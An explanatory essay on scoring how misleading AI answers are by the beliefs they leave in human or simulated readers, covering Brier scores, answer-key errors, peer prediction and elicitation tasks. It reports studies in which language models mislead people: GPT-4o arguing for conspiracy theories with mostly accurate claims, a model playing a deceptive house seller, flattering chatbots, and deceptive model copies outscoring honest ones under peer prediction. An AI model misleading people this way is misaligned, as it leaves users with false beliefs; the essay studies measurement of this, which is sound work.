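# Measuring How Misleading AI Answers Are by the Beliefs They Produce in Human and Simulated Receivers

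## Scoring an AI answer by what people believe after reading it

An AI answer is misleading to the extent that it leaves a reader's beliefs less accurate than a stated alternative would have, such as no answer or a fuller one. To measure this, researchers give the answer to receivers, who are either people or language models playing the part of people, and ask what they believe after reading it. They then score those beliefs against an answer key that records what is true. Ordinary fact-checking scores the text instead, and the two methods can give the same answer very different scores.

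### What checking each sentence misses

Most automatic checks of long AI answers work on small pieces. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes two widely used tools. FActScore breaks an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and compares each with Wikipedia. SAFE uses Google Search results instead. Such tools catch invented dates and wrong names, but not a false conclusion that none of the pieces states. Keeping sentences whole helps somewhat, but *ElementCheck* (2026), which presents a checker that does this, acknowledges that the checker only partly handles evidence spread over several paragraphs and broader causal inference.

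*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than its premises support. The survey accepts this as a real limit on those methods. Better logic does not remove it, because a soundness check covers only what the words mean, not what people take from them.

People often exploit this difference. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) describe a furniture maker whose friend admires the workmanship of a desk in his office. The desk came from a shop, but the furniture maker replies "thank you", and the friend leaves thinking he built it. They take a full lie to have three parts: an intent to deceive, words that are literally false, and a listener who ends up with a false impression. Paltering has the intent and the false impression, but not the false words.

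Language models can also mislead people with mostly accurate claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one condition, they told the model to argue for the theory using only accurate information. An automatic fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, but only 5.9% of the model's claims in that condition. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.55 points on a 100-point scale. The few false claims may explain some of the rise, but a claim-by-claim check would have passed nearly everything the model wrote.

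Misleadingness as defined here doesn't require intent, unlike paltering. An AI system may leave out a crucial fact because nobody asked for it or because the system never had it, and the reader ends up as wrong as if the omission were deliberate. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, similarly defines misleadingness in public discourse as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the message's statements are true. One of Yi's examples is a post with accurate poverty figures that encourages readers to credit one president and blame the next, with too little about the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes in between. Yi's dataset labels the interpretation readers are likely to form. The studies of AI answers go further by asking receivers what they believe after reading.

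### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a drug works, and it answers that 8 of 10 patients who took it recovered. This is true, but it omits that 8 of 10 patients on placebo in the same trial also recovered. Assume the drug has no effect, although a trial of 20 patients is too small to establish that. Reading the answer raises the person's probability that the drug works from 0.4 to 0.8.

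The usual way to score such a belief is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A score of 0 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. Here the claim is false, so the score is the square of the stated probability.

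| What the reader saw | Belief that the drug works | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| The partial answer | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| The partial answer, suspecting an omission | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Both recovery figures | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A sentence checker gives the partial answer full marks, even though the trusting reader's error quadruples. She can be misled without becoming certain of anything false. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that a signal can mislead someone merely by moving her credences (degrees of belief) further from the truth. In their example, a big bet at poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor holds a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make him fold.

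Squaring the error gives readers a reason to state the probability they actually believe. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. If she states 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and states 1, it is 0.30. In general, when the true chance is p and the stated one is q, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Absolute distance from the truth is not a proper scoring rule, because the same reader expects a distance of 0.42 if she states 0.7 and only 0.30 if she states 1.

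The logarithm of the probability given to the truth is also a proper scoring rule. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model with this rule but avoided it for evaluation, because a reader who gives the true answer zero probability incurs an infinite penalty.

Different studies may also report Brier scores on different scales. Some researchers add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which makes the worst score 2 instead of 1. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how flattering chatbots affect novices, uses that version and reports an average of 0.69 on a screening quiz. On that scale, the trusting reader above would score 1.28.

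### Four choices behind every score

To score an answer this way, a researcher has to decide whose beliefs to measure, which question to ask, what to count as the truth, and what to compare the answer with. Each decision can change the score that the same answer gets.

The drug example shows that the error depends on who reads the answer. If half the readers are trusting and half suspicious, the average error after the partial answer is 0.40, against 0.64 if all are trusting. Averaging the two beliefs first gives 0.6, and squaring that gives 0.36, which understates the error. Band and colleagues build this dependence on the reader into their definitions. They treat a reader as a function that takes a question and a text and returns probabilities, and they call a model calibrated only with respect to a particular reader. They told the readers in their study to ignore what they already knew,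 because the researchers cared about users who rely heavily on the model. A doctor who knows to ask about the placebo group would be a different function, so a model calibrated for those readers may not be calibrated for the doctor.

The trusting reader could correctly tell a researcher how many patients recovered on the drug. Her mistake shows up only if the researcher asks what she concluded, so whoever writes the questions has to guess in advance which conclusions an answer invites.

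The score depends just as much on the answer key. If the key wrongly listed the drug as effective, the partial answer would seem to cut the reader's error from 0.36 to 0.04, and full disclosure would seem to mislead her, raising her error to 0.81. No scoring rule can correct a wrong key, and the key is open to dispute on questions where experts disagree.

The score also depends on what the answer is compared with. The partial answer adds 0.48 to the trusting reader's error compared with no answer, and 0.63 compared with full disclosure. For the suspicious reader, the figures are 0 and 0.15. The answer did not change his belief, but it left out information that would have helped him. Whether to call that misleading is partly a choice of words, so a score means little unless the comparison is stated. Costello and colleagues compared participants' beliefs with the same people's beliefs before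 the conversation. They did not include a group without a relevant conversation because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in such groups.

### The precedent in advertising

Consumer researchers studied much of this problem more than forty years ago. Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981), in *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, argued that regulators should judge an advertisement by consumers' beliefs rather than its claims, because a true claim can do a good deal of harm and a false one does none if nobody believes it. They chose ten magazine advertisements that they judged to conflict with the facts at some point, and made a corrected version of each. Their analysis covered 82 people from parent-teacher, church and women's organisations in and around Chicago. Each person saw some original and some corrected advertisements, and also answered questions about products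 whose advertisements they had not seen.

The no-advertisement condition was needed because a false belief can be common without the advertisement having caused it. After an advertisement that called a granola bar "wholesome", 82% of viewers overestimated how nutritious the bar was, but so did 87% of people who had not seen the advertisement. By contrast, 92% of people who saw a banana advertisement underestimated the calories in a banana, against 44% of those who had not seen it. The advertisement gave a figure of about 85 calories, when a medium banana has 101, and half the viewers answered exactly 85. Russo and colleagues called such an increase in false belief incremental misleadingness, and found it in two of the ten advertisements, this one and one for a Chevrolet.

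Their cigarette case is the closest to the drug example. Carlton truthfully advertised that it had the lowest tar of any brand, but its list of rivals left out those with nearly as little. Of the people who saw the advertisement, 92% overestimated the tar in the second-lowest brand, but so did 94% of people who saw no advertisement. Comparing these two groups would therefore not show the advertisement to be misleading. When the researchers substituted a list of the brands that really were lowest, the share who overestimated fell to 40%. They called this exploitive misleadingness, meaning that the advertisement benefits from a false belief it did not create, and found it in four advertisements besides the two that had increased false beliefs. Nearly everyone who saw either version of the Carlton advertisement knew that Carlton was lowest, so the corrected list reduced the false belief without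 undermining the true claim.

Advertisers could object that comparing an advertisement with a corrected version obliges them to educate the public. Russo and colleagues replied that regulators often have good reason to require information, as with drug warnings, and that whether an advertisement misleads is a separate question from how much harm the false belief does. The objection is stronger for AI answers, because they can never include everything relevant. It is weakest when the missing fact undermines the conclusion readers would draw from the stated fact, as the placebo figure does.

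The experiment was small, with each percentage based on 15 to 46 people, so its failure to find an effect for some advertisements is weak evidence that they had none. It also measured only how many people were wrong, so someone who said the rival cigarette had 2 milligrams of tar counted the same as someone who said 10. It included only errors that helped the seller, on the theory that sellers will correct the others themselves. An AI answer usually has no such seller, and squared error penalises mistakes in either direction, with large ones penalised much more heavily than small ones.

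Asking people what they believe can create the belief being measured. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found that less involved consumers may complete an implied claim only when a researcher asks about it, which makes the advertisement look deceptive when it was not. Andrews and Maronick (1995) report that the US Federal Trade Commission nonetheless often gives substantial weight to evidence from outside the advertisement, including consumer studies, in cases about implied claims.

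### Changing a belief and damaging it

When a study records only how far beliefs move, it is easy to confuse persuading people with misleading them. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them. The two shifts are about the same size, but since nearly all the theories were false, the first made people less accurate and the second made them more accurate.

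Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, compare measures that differ on this point. Say a seller's remark raises a buyer's belief that a house has a garage from 0.2 to 0.9. A measure they call deceptive regret is 0.7 whether or not there is a garage. Their own measure, belief misalignment, is the buyer's final distance from the facts minus the initial distance, which gives +0.7 if there is no garage and −0.7 if there is. (For longer conversations, both measures divide by the number of the seller's remarks.) Across 60 dialogues, belief misalignment correlated at 0.788 with human ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.738 for deceptive regret and 0.609 for a count of false statements. The garage example is a better argument for belief misalignment than these correlations, because the gap between the top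 two is weak evidence with 20 raters and a language model supplied the buyer's beliefs.

With more than two possibilities, a message can raise the probability a receiver gives to a false state and still make the receiver's beliefs more accurate overall. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of any false one. Fallis and Lewis think this definition is too broad, and one of their cases helps show why. Three states are equally likely, the second is true, and a message rules out the third. The receiver's probabilities for the first two states each rise from a third to a half. The message is misleading by Skyrms's definition because the first state is false, but the Brier score, summed over the three states, improves from 0.67 to 0.50.

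### Calibration and reliance

Studies of AI answers also report calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Calibration is measured over many judgements. Suppose a reader answers 20 questions with an AI system's help. She is 90% confident on ten of them and gets six right, and 60% confident on the other ten and also gets six right. The gap between her confidence and her accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.15, which is called the expected calibration error (ECE).

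Band and colleagues warn that a low ECE can be worthless. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence, its ECE is zero, but nobody can use those confidence levels to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The Brier score does reflect this problem, since constant 60% confidence scores 0.24 on average, while someone who knew which answers were right would score zero.

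Other researchers record what people do with an answer. Overreliance means accepting or acting on an AI answer that is wrong, and a single such case is a false acceptance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling of trust, since people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Agreement with the AI does not reveal overreliance either, a point that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes about the measures in common use. Suppose an AI system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. One user accepts only the 80 right answers, while another accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Both agree with the system 80% of the time, but the second user has made 16 false acceptances and rejected 16 correct answers, which is underreliance.

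Decisions are a coarser measure than beliefs. If a misleading answer raises a patient's belief from 0.4 to 0.8, she changes her decision if she would take the drug at any probability above 0.5, but not if she requires 0.9, even though her belief has changed just as much. Studies of reliance that grade an answer by its wording can also miss the effect of true but partial answers. The statement that 8 of 10 patients recovered is correct, so a reader who accepts it has not accepted anything false, and such a study would record her as having relied on the AI appropriately.

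## Deciding which beliefs are true

Researchers need an answer key to score a reader's beliefs. They have taken these keys from exams, experts, automated fact-checkers, later events and invented worlds. These sources differ in how often they are wrong and in which questions they can settle.

### Where answer keys come from

The easiest way to get an answer key is to use questions that someone else has already answered. Band and colleagues took pairs of questions and answers from existing datasets and had a language model turn each question into a request for a paragraph. They then scored the probability that a reader of the paragraph gave to the dataset's answer. This method provides many test questions, but only ones with short, settled answers. Researchers could use such a key to detect that a paragraph left readers wrong about who won a battle, but not that it gave them a lopsided idea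 of why the war began.

Exam keys also contain mistakes. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, has an item that asks for a biotic (living) factor in population growth. According to *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), the key marks the destruction of the ozone layer as correct, but the right answer is a sudden drop in the animals' food. The same audit found a question in another dataset that asks what a self-referential book by "Kramer" might be about. The keyed answer is a coffee table, which makes sense only to people who remember one episode of *Seinfeld*, so a reader who hesitates between a coffee table and a bedside table has not been misled.

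Experts can judge answers that no dataset covers. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), specialists in life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal, reviewed answers from language models and found incorrect or misleading information in 37.2% of them. But some reviewers said they might mark an accurate answer as misleading because of its explanation or formatting, so a single yes-or-no verdict can combine several different faults. The experts also had to guess what a reader would conclude. In a study with real receivers, experts need only judge what is true, because researchers can measure what the receivers conclude.

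An automated fact-checker can check far more claims than a panel can. Costello and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate 95,707 claims from their conversations, as well as the conspiracy theories themselves. The model's ratings depend on what it finds online, so they are probably more reliable for a famous theory than for a claim about a local hospital.

Researchers can check beliefs about the future against what eventually happens. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a trial by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks, and one group earned rewards under a proper scoring rule. The trial tested scoring methods, but its design is easy to adapt to AI answers. A receiver reads an answer about an election and states a probability, and the researcher waits for the result. No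 model can have memorised the outcome. However, the researcher has to wait, and some questions never resolve. Lehmann gives the example of a policy that a government decided against, whose effects nobody will observe.

In an artificial world the experimenter makes up the facts, so the answer key has no errors. Abdulhai and colleagues gave a list of a house's features to a model playing the seller, then compared the buyer's beliefs with the list. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) has a language model guide a fictional tourist who must pick one of three mushrooms, each worth the sum of the values of its features. A true statement such as "Red is 0" can be no help to the tourist, and a false one such as "Spots are +2" can lead to a better mushroom. Because the experimenter knows every value, she can score the tourist's belief and choice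 separately. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), which introduced this kind of game, also allows a test of whether the listener's beliefs lead to good choices among other options in the same world, since an exaggeration that helped with one set of mushrooms may do harm with the next.

The weakness of invented worlds is that receivers know nothing about them beforehand and cannot look anything up. A buyer who trusts a seller about an imaginary house may be much warier of claims about a medicine she has taken for years.

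### What the questions leave out

Even a perfect answer key covers only the questions the researcher asks. In the drug example, where the AI system leaves out the placebo figure, suppose the researcher asks ten true-or-false questions. Nine are about facts stated in the answer, and the last is whether the drug works, which it does not. Someone who has seen no answer gives a probability of 0.5 on each of the nine and 0.4 on the last, for an average squared error of 0.24. The trusting reader is certain and right on the nine and gives 0.8 on the last, so her average is 0.06. By this measure, the misleading answer made her beliefs much more accurate, even though it moved her further from the truth about whether the drug works.

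Questions reveal an omission only if at least one of them depends on the omitted fact. *Beware of deception* (2023), a study of how to detect half-truths automatically, gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for India's e-census. The claim leaves out that the government will provide them. Asking whether people have to buy a gadget would reveal the problem, while asking only whether gadgets are mandatory would not.

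Researchers often write their questions from a source document, which limits the questions to what the source contains. *KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), for instance, tests readers of science news on questions written from the abstract of the paper being reported, and replaces any question that the abstract cannot answer. It presents the score as a measure of whether an article conveys the source's claims. If an abstract left out a placebo group, no question could cover it, and an article that also left it out would not lose points for it.

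The remedy is to write the questions from a fuller record than the text being tested. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) does something similar for company filings, with annotators reading each passage alongside evidence from later enforcement actions or corrected accounts. A filing that credits customer demand for a rise in revenue may look fine by itself, but it is misleading if the rise came from recording sales too early. An answer key built this way covers only omissions that somebody has already exposed, so it may miss the most successful ones.

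Other coverage of the same events can serve as the fuller record. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) uses it to detect what a news story omits, and sorts the omissions into eight types, such as missing background and missing comparisons. One type, simplifying complex issues, was more common in real news than in fake news. Counting every omission would therefore penalise ordinary good summaries, so a measure should count only omissions that would have changed the reader's belief if the missing fact had been included.

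Comparing beliefs before and after a conversation can also miss an omission, even when the questions cover the omitted fact. If a seller never mentions that a house has no garage, a buyer who starts with a 0.5 probability that it has one may well end with the same estimate. Her error has not changed, so the belief misalignment measure of Abdulhai and colleagues adds nothing to the seller's score.

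### What errors in the key do

Suppose that a random 10% of the labels in a true-or-false key are wrong. A reader who is certain of every right answer has a squared error of 0 on nine questions in ten and 1 on the tenth, so her expected score is 0.10. A reader who gives each right answer a probability of 0.9 has a better expected score, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, even though she knows less.

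This happens because a proper scoring rule makes it best to state the probability that the key will say "true", which differs from the probability that the claim is true. With a label-error rate of e and a true belief of p, the best report is e + p(1 − 2e). Someone who is 70% sure should say 0.66 if e is 0.1. Applied to a set of questions like the drug example, where the claim is always false, the same error rate gives these figures:

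| Belief in the false claim | Squared error, correct key | Expected squared error, 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain and right) | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 (after both recovery figures) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 (no answer) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 (after the partial answer) | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The partial answer still scores worst, but its measured harm relative to no answer falls from 0.48 to 0.40. Random label errors therefore tend to make a badly misleading answer look less misleading.

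The reward for hedging is e², which is 0.01 here. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning is faithful, cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU. At that rate the reward would be less than 0.005, which is a small incentive on average. But errors are more common in some subjects, including virology and professional medicine, and at a rate of 30% the reward would be 0.09. The reward is also larger under the logarithmic rule that Band and colleagues used for training. With 10% of labels wrong, a reader who assigns the true answer a probability of 0.99 has an expected penalty of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for a reader who assigns it 0.9.

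Errors in an answer key can make well-informed people or models look overconfident. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), specialists checked the 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Only 668 passed unchanged. The specialists repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On items where they had corrected the question or the answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100. Across the full set of text questions, the calibration error fell from 45 to 36. Part of the improvement may come from the method, because language models helped to flag doubtful items and propose repairs, which could have pulled the key towards answers that models tend to give. But the specialists made the final decisions, and the improvement is large enough to take seriously.

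It takes less work to find errors by reviewing only the questions that nearly every model gets "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for several statistics exams and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. But this method misses a wrong key if the models make the same mistake. Careful review by hand can also leave errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its own corrections of 100 MMLU mathematics questions with another team's, and the two sets of corrections differed slightly.

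If the labels' error rate, e, is known, the score can allow for it. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) gives a formula for this. When errors are equally likely in both directions, the corrected score is 1 − e times the reader's squared error against the recorded label, minus e times her squared error against the opposite label, all divided by 1 − 2e. At an error rate of 10%, a reader who is certain and right gets −0.125 when the label is correct and 1.125 when it is wrong, which averages to zero. A reader who gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 averages 0.01. Both averages match the scores that an error-free answer key would give. Individual scores vary more after the correction, so a study needs more questions. The correction also assumes that the error rate is the same for all the questions it covers, and the MMLU errors suggest that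 this is often false.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Some questions have no correct label. Whether a drug that prevents a few heart attacks is worth daily nausea depends on how much the patient minds nausea. A researcher can score only what the reader believes about the heart attacks and the nausea, and not whether the reader thinks the drug is worth taking. This method will miss an answer that conveys both facts but pushes the reader towards one way of weighing them, though it is hard to call such an answer misleading about a fact.

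Other questions have a true answer, but experts disagree about it. Zhai and colleagues classed items that depended on unresolved disagreement as uncertain. Of the humanities and social science items that had not passed the first check, fewer than 30% had answers that were confirmed, and the specialists marked most of the rest as uncertain, not wrong. A researcher who keeps only verified items gets a more reliable answer key, but can't test answers on many disputed subjects.

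One substitute is the spread of expert opinion. Suppose 70 of 100 experts think the drug works. If a researcher scores a reader's probability q against each expert's vote by squared error, the average is (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest when q is 0.7. Band and colleagues already define their target as a distribution over possible answers, so their framework could use the distribution of expert votes as the target.

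The method treats the share of surveyed experts who believe a claim as the probability that the claim is true. This can fail even when the experts are sensible. If all 100 think a drug is 60% likely to work and each must vote yes or no, all 100 vote yes, and a reader who is certain gets the best score. Asking the experts for probabilities fixes this problem, but not errors they share. If they all rely on the same flawed trial, their 100 opinions are no better evidence than one. A more modest use of the survey is to ask the reader what share of experts believe the claim. That question has a factual answer, and a reader who says 95% when the experts are split has been misled about the state of the debate, whichever side turns out to be right.

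Another substitute for an answer key is what the receiver believes after fuller disclosure. If more information changes her mind, the first answer presumably left out something that mattered to her. Costello and colleagues' study offers a rough test. After a model without its safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants had a second conversation in which a model corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points on a 100-point scale, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The fall shows that the first conversation had misled them. But their belief was near the middle of the scale both at the start and after the correction, although most of the theories were false. Using the corrected belief as the answer key would have meant taking a roughly even chance as the truth.

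Disclosure also depends on who chooses what to disclose, because a one-sided correction also changes beliefs. Disclosure fails when receivers share a mistake in reasoning. For example, readers who think any high recovery rate proves that a drug works will answer 0.8 whether or not they see the placebo figure, so comparing their answers shows no harm from leaving it out.

### Scoring reports against other people's reports

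Economists have long studied how to reward honest reports that nobody can check. Their peer-prediction methods score each person's report by its relation to other people's. The simplest version pays two people when their answers match, which rewards common knowledge and discourages more expert answers. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but doubts that others will is better off writing "lynx".

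Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which compares a group's median report with the median of a second group. In their trial, people scored this way forecast more accurately than people who were simply asked. However, the scored group was told to predict the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, so the trial mainly shows that a good reference group is useful. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found only sparse, weak evidence that they work, partly because most are too complicated for participants to understand.

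More elaborate versions try to remove the reward for uninformative agreement. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on the idea of comparing people's reports across several tasks. In a simple form, the score is how often two people's reports match on the same question minus how often they match on different questions. If everyone always says "true", the two rates are equal and everyone scores zero.

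This does not help if people agree on something that varies from question to question but has little to do with the truth. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students grading each other's essays. Students can notice length and grammar in seconds, and if they all grade on those, they will agree without having read the essays. Gao and colleagues prove that no method in a broad class that uses only the graders' reports can guarantee that honest, careful grading earns the highest reward. They recommend having a trusted grader check a random sample and giving a fixed reward for everything else. This needs fewer trusted checks than combining checks with peer prediction, under a condition that all the applicable methods they knew of met.

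*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It rewards one model's answer for helping a third model, called the expert, predict a second model's answer. The score is the logarithm of the probability the expert assigns to the second answer after seeing the first, minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned before. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is 0.47, and if it falls to 0.2, the score is −0.92. The basic proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other. A second proof relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups.

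Average peer prediction scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge the correlation was negative (−0.56). Peer prediction therefore looks least reliable in the subjects where an answer key is hardest to find. The number of deceptive models also matters. In a test with four copies of one model, the deceptive copies scored worse than the honest ones when only one was deceptive, but better once there were two. With a much smaller model as the expert, honest answers still scored higher when the four were evenly split.

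These methods have a more basic problem when used to measure misleadingness. They are designed to make people report what they believe, and a misled reader can honestly report a false belief. If 100 people read the partial answer about the drug and all say 0.8, each matches the group exactly but has a squared error of 0.64. Liu and Chen's method has the same weakness. It estimates how often people are wrong from how often two or three of them agree, assuming that their errors are independent given the truth. Readers of the same misleading text make the same error, so their agreement makes them look accurate. Drawing the comparison group from people who read something else would help, provided that what they read was better.

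Peer prediction is therefore best kept for questions that nobody can check. Lehmann points out that scoring against the truth is better whenever the truth is available, and that it doesn't have to be available for every question. If forecasters know that at least one of ten studies will be repeated, but not which one, they have a reason to be honest about all ten. A researcher with money for a few careful expert checks can use them in the same way.

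### The truth or the best-supported belief

A correct key can still give an honest answer a bad score. Suppose the drug does work slightly, but the trial of 20 patients was too small to show it. A reader who saw both recovery figures sensibly puts the probability that the drug works at 0.1, yet she scores far worse than a reader who saw only the flattering figure and puts it at 0.8. Scoring beliefs against the truth therefore makes the fuller answer count as the misleading one, even though the partial answer left its reader further from the belief that the evidence supported.

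The conflict mostly disappears over many questions. If 10% of a large number of drugs with trials like this one turn out to work, the right belief on the evidence is 0.1. Readers who see both figures and hold that belief have an average squared error of 0.09, while readers who see only the flattering figure and believe 0.8 average 0.58. The difference, 0.49, is the squared distance between 0.8 and 0.1. Scoring against the truth therefore gives the same average penalty for departing from the evidence as scoring against the evidence, plus an amount due to chance that is the same for every reader.

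The luck averages out only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about one drug can all depend on the same surprising result, and then a truth key may rank the answers backwards on all ten. In a small study, or one about a single event, the best-supported belief is the fairer target, but someone has to judge what the evidence supports, which brings back the problems of expert judgement. Costello and colleagues partly avoid choosing between truth and the best-supported belief by using conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims that deserve little credence. Nearly all the theories in their study were also false, so the two targets agree.

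A measure of misleadingness should judge beliefs against the evidence that a careful person could have found, because an answer can mislead without intent. A key built only from the AI system's own evidence would be reasonable for deciding whether the system was honest. But if the system never had the placebo figure, its answer may have fairly reflected what it knew, and that key would rate the answer as not misleading.

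## How experiments elicit people's beliefs

Researchers have to infer what a reader believes from something the reader does, such as moving a slider or accepting an answer, so the task they choose affects which misleading answers a study can detect.

### Ratings, choices and tests

The most direct method is to ask people for a number. Costello and colleagues had participants describe a conspiracy theory in their own words, and a language model condensed each description into one sentence. Participants rated that sentence on a slider from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), talked to the AI system, and rated it again. A slider can record small changes, and its ratings can be used directly to calculate a Brier score if people treat the scale as a probability. But they may not, since someone who chooses 50 may think the theory has an even chance of being true or may have no opinion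 about it.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students choose between two answers to a reasoning question and separately rate their confidence from 0% to 100%. Students did both again after a conversation with an AI system. Some would have switched answers anyway, so the researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's initial confidence. The estimate ranges from 50% for a student with no confidence to 0% for one who is certain. It averaged 40% on the questions used for the main tests, so the AI system had to change more than 40% of answers to show any effect. This correction assumes that students read the scale as the researchers did. If a student took "50% confident" to mean a coin toss, the estimate would be 25% when it should be 50%, and the researchers would attribute some chance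 switches to the AI system.

Other studies record decisions. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a model to sound confident only when it was likely to be right. They showed people answers to trivia questions, told them the answers came from a teammate, and had them accept or reject each one. With this method, researchers can count false acceptances directly, but they can't distinguish a reader who thinks an answer has a 0.6 probability of being right from one who thinks it has a 0.95 probability, since both will probably accept it.

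*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compares ways to improve people's use of AI advice, adds an earlier step by having participants answer a question alone before they see the model's advice and answer again. When the advice conflicts with the first answer, the second answer shows whether the advice changed the participant's mind. One measure is the share of cases with wrong advice in which people kept their own answer. If they kept it in 12 of 20 such cases, the score is 0.6. Keeping a wrong answer also counts as a success if the advice was a different wrong answer, so the measure describes how people treat advice rather than how accurate their final answers are.

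In *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a trivia question and the beginning of an AI system's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", with the answer hidden. They could rely on the system or say they would look the answer up later. Relying gained points if the system was right and lost points if it was wrong, while choosing to look it up scored zero.

The points set a threshold for relying. If a right answer gains g points and a wrong one loses l, a player who thinks the system is right with probability p expects pg − (1 − p)l points from relying. This is above zero when p is greater than l/(g + l). With equal gains and losses the threshold is 0.5, and if a loss is three times as large as a gain, it is 0.75. Here is what the different tasks would record for three readers of a wrong answer, assuming that people accept anything they think is more likely right than wrong:

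| Belief that the wrong answer is right | Squared error | Accept or reject | Rely or look up, with losses three times gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | Reject | Look up |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | Accept | Look up |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Accept | Rely |

By varying the penalty, a researcher could therefore narrow down a participant's belief without asking for a number. The game still differs from ordinary use because, in the game, looking something up takes no time and never produces the right answer. Because participants never see the answer, the method can test the effect of a confident tone but not the effect of omitting a placebo figure.

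Multiple-choice tests measure what readers have learned. Soós and colleagues asked people six questions about each piece of science writing, before and after they read it. Two were true-or-false, two asked for stated facts, and two required an inference. Each question had an "I do not know" option, which the researchers scored as wrong but also recorded separately. Measuring misleadingness requires that separate record. If ten people choose "I do not know" when asked whether a drug works, then read that 8 of 10 patients recovered and all wrongly answer yes, their accuracy is zero both times. A score based on accuracy alone would miss the ten false beliefs the text created.

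Scoring "I do not know" as wrong also encourages guessing. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so guessing raises the expected score unless "I do not know" earns at least a quarter of a point.

Readers who already know most of the answers on a test can improve only a little, so Soós and colleagues also divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. A reader who goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and one who goes from 0.8 to 0.9 both score 0.5. This adjustment is less suitable for text that lowers accuracy. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 scores −1 and a fall from 0.2 to zero scores −0.25, though both readers lost the same number of correct answers.

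All these tasks ask readers the researcher's question, which can itself create the belief, as Johar found with advertisements. Asking readers to restate the answer in their own words avoids this. After the partial answer about the drug, one reader might write that 8 of 10 patients recovered, and another that the drug cures most people. The second reader has plainly drawn the false conclusion, but the first may have drawn it too without writing it down, so restatements probably undercount false beliefs.

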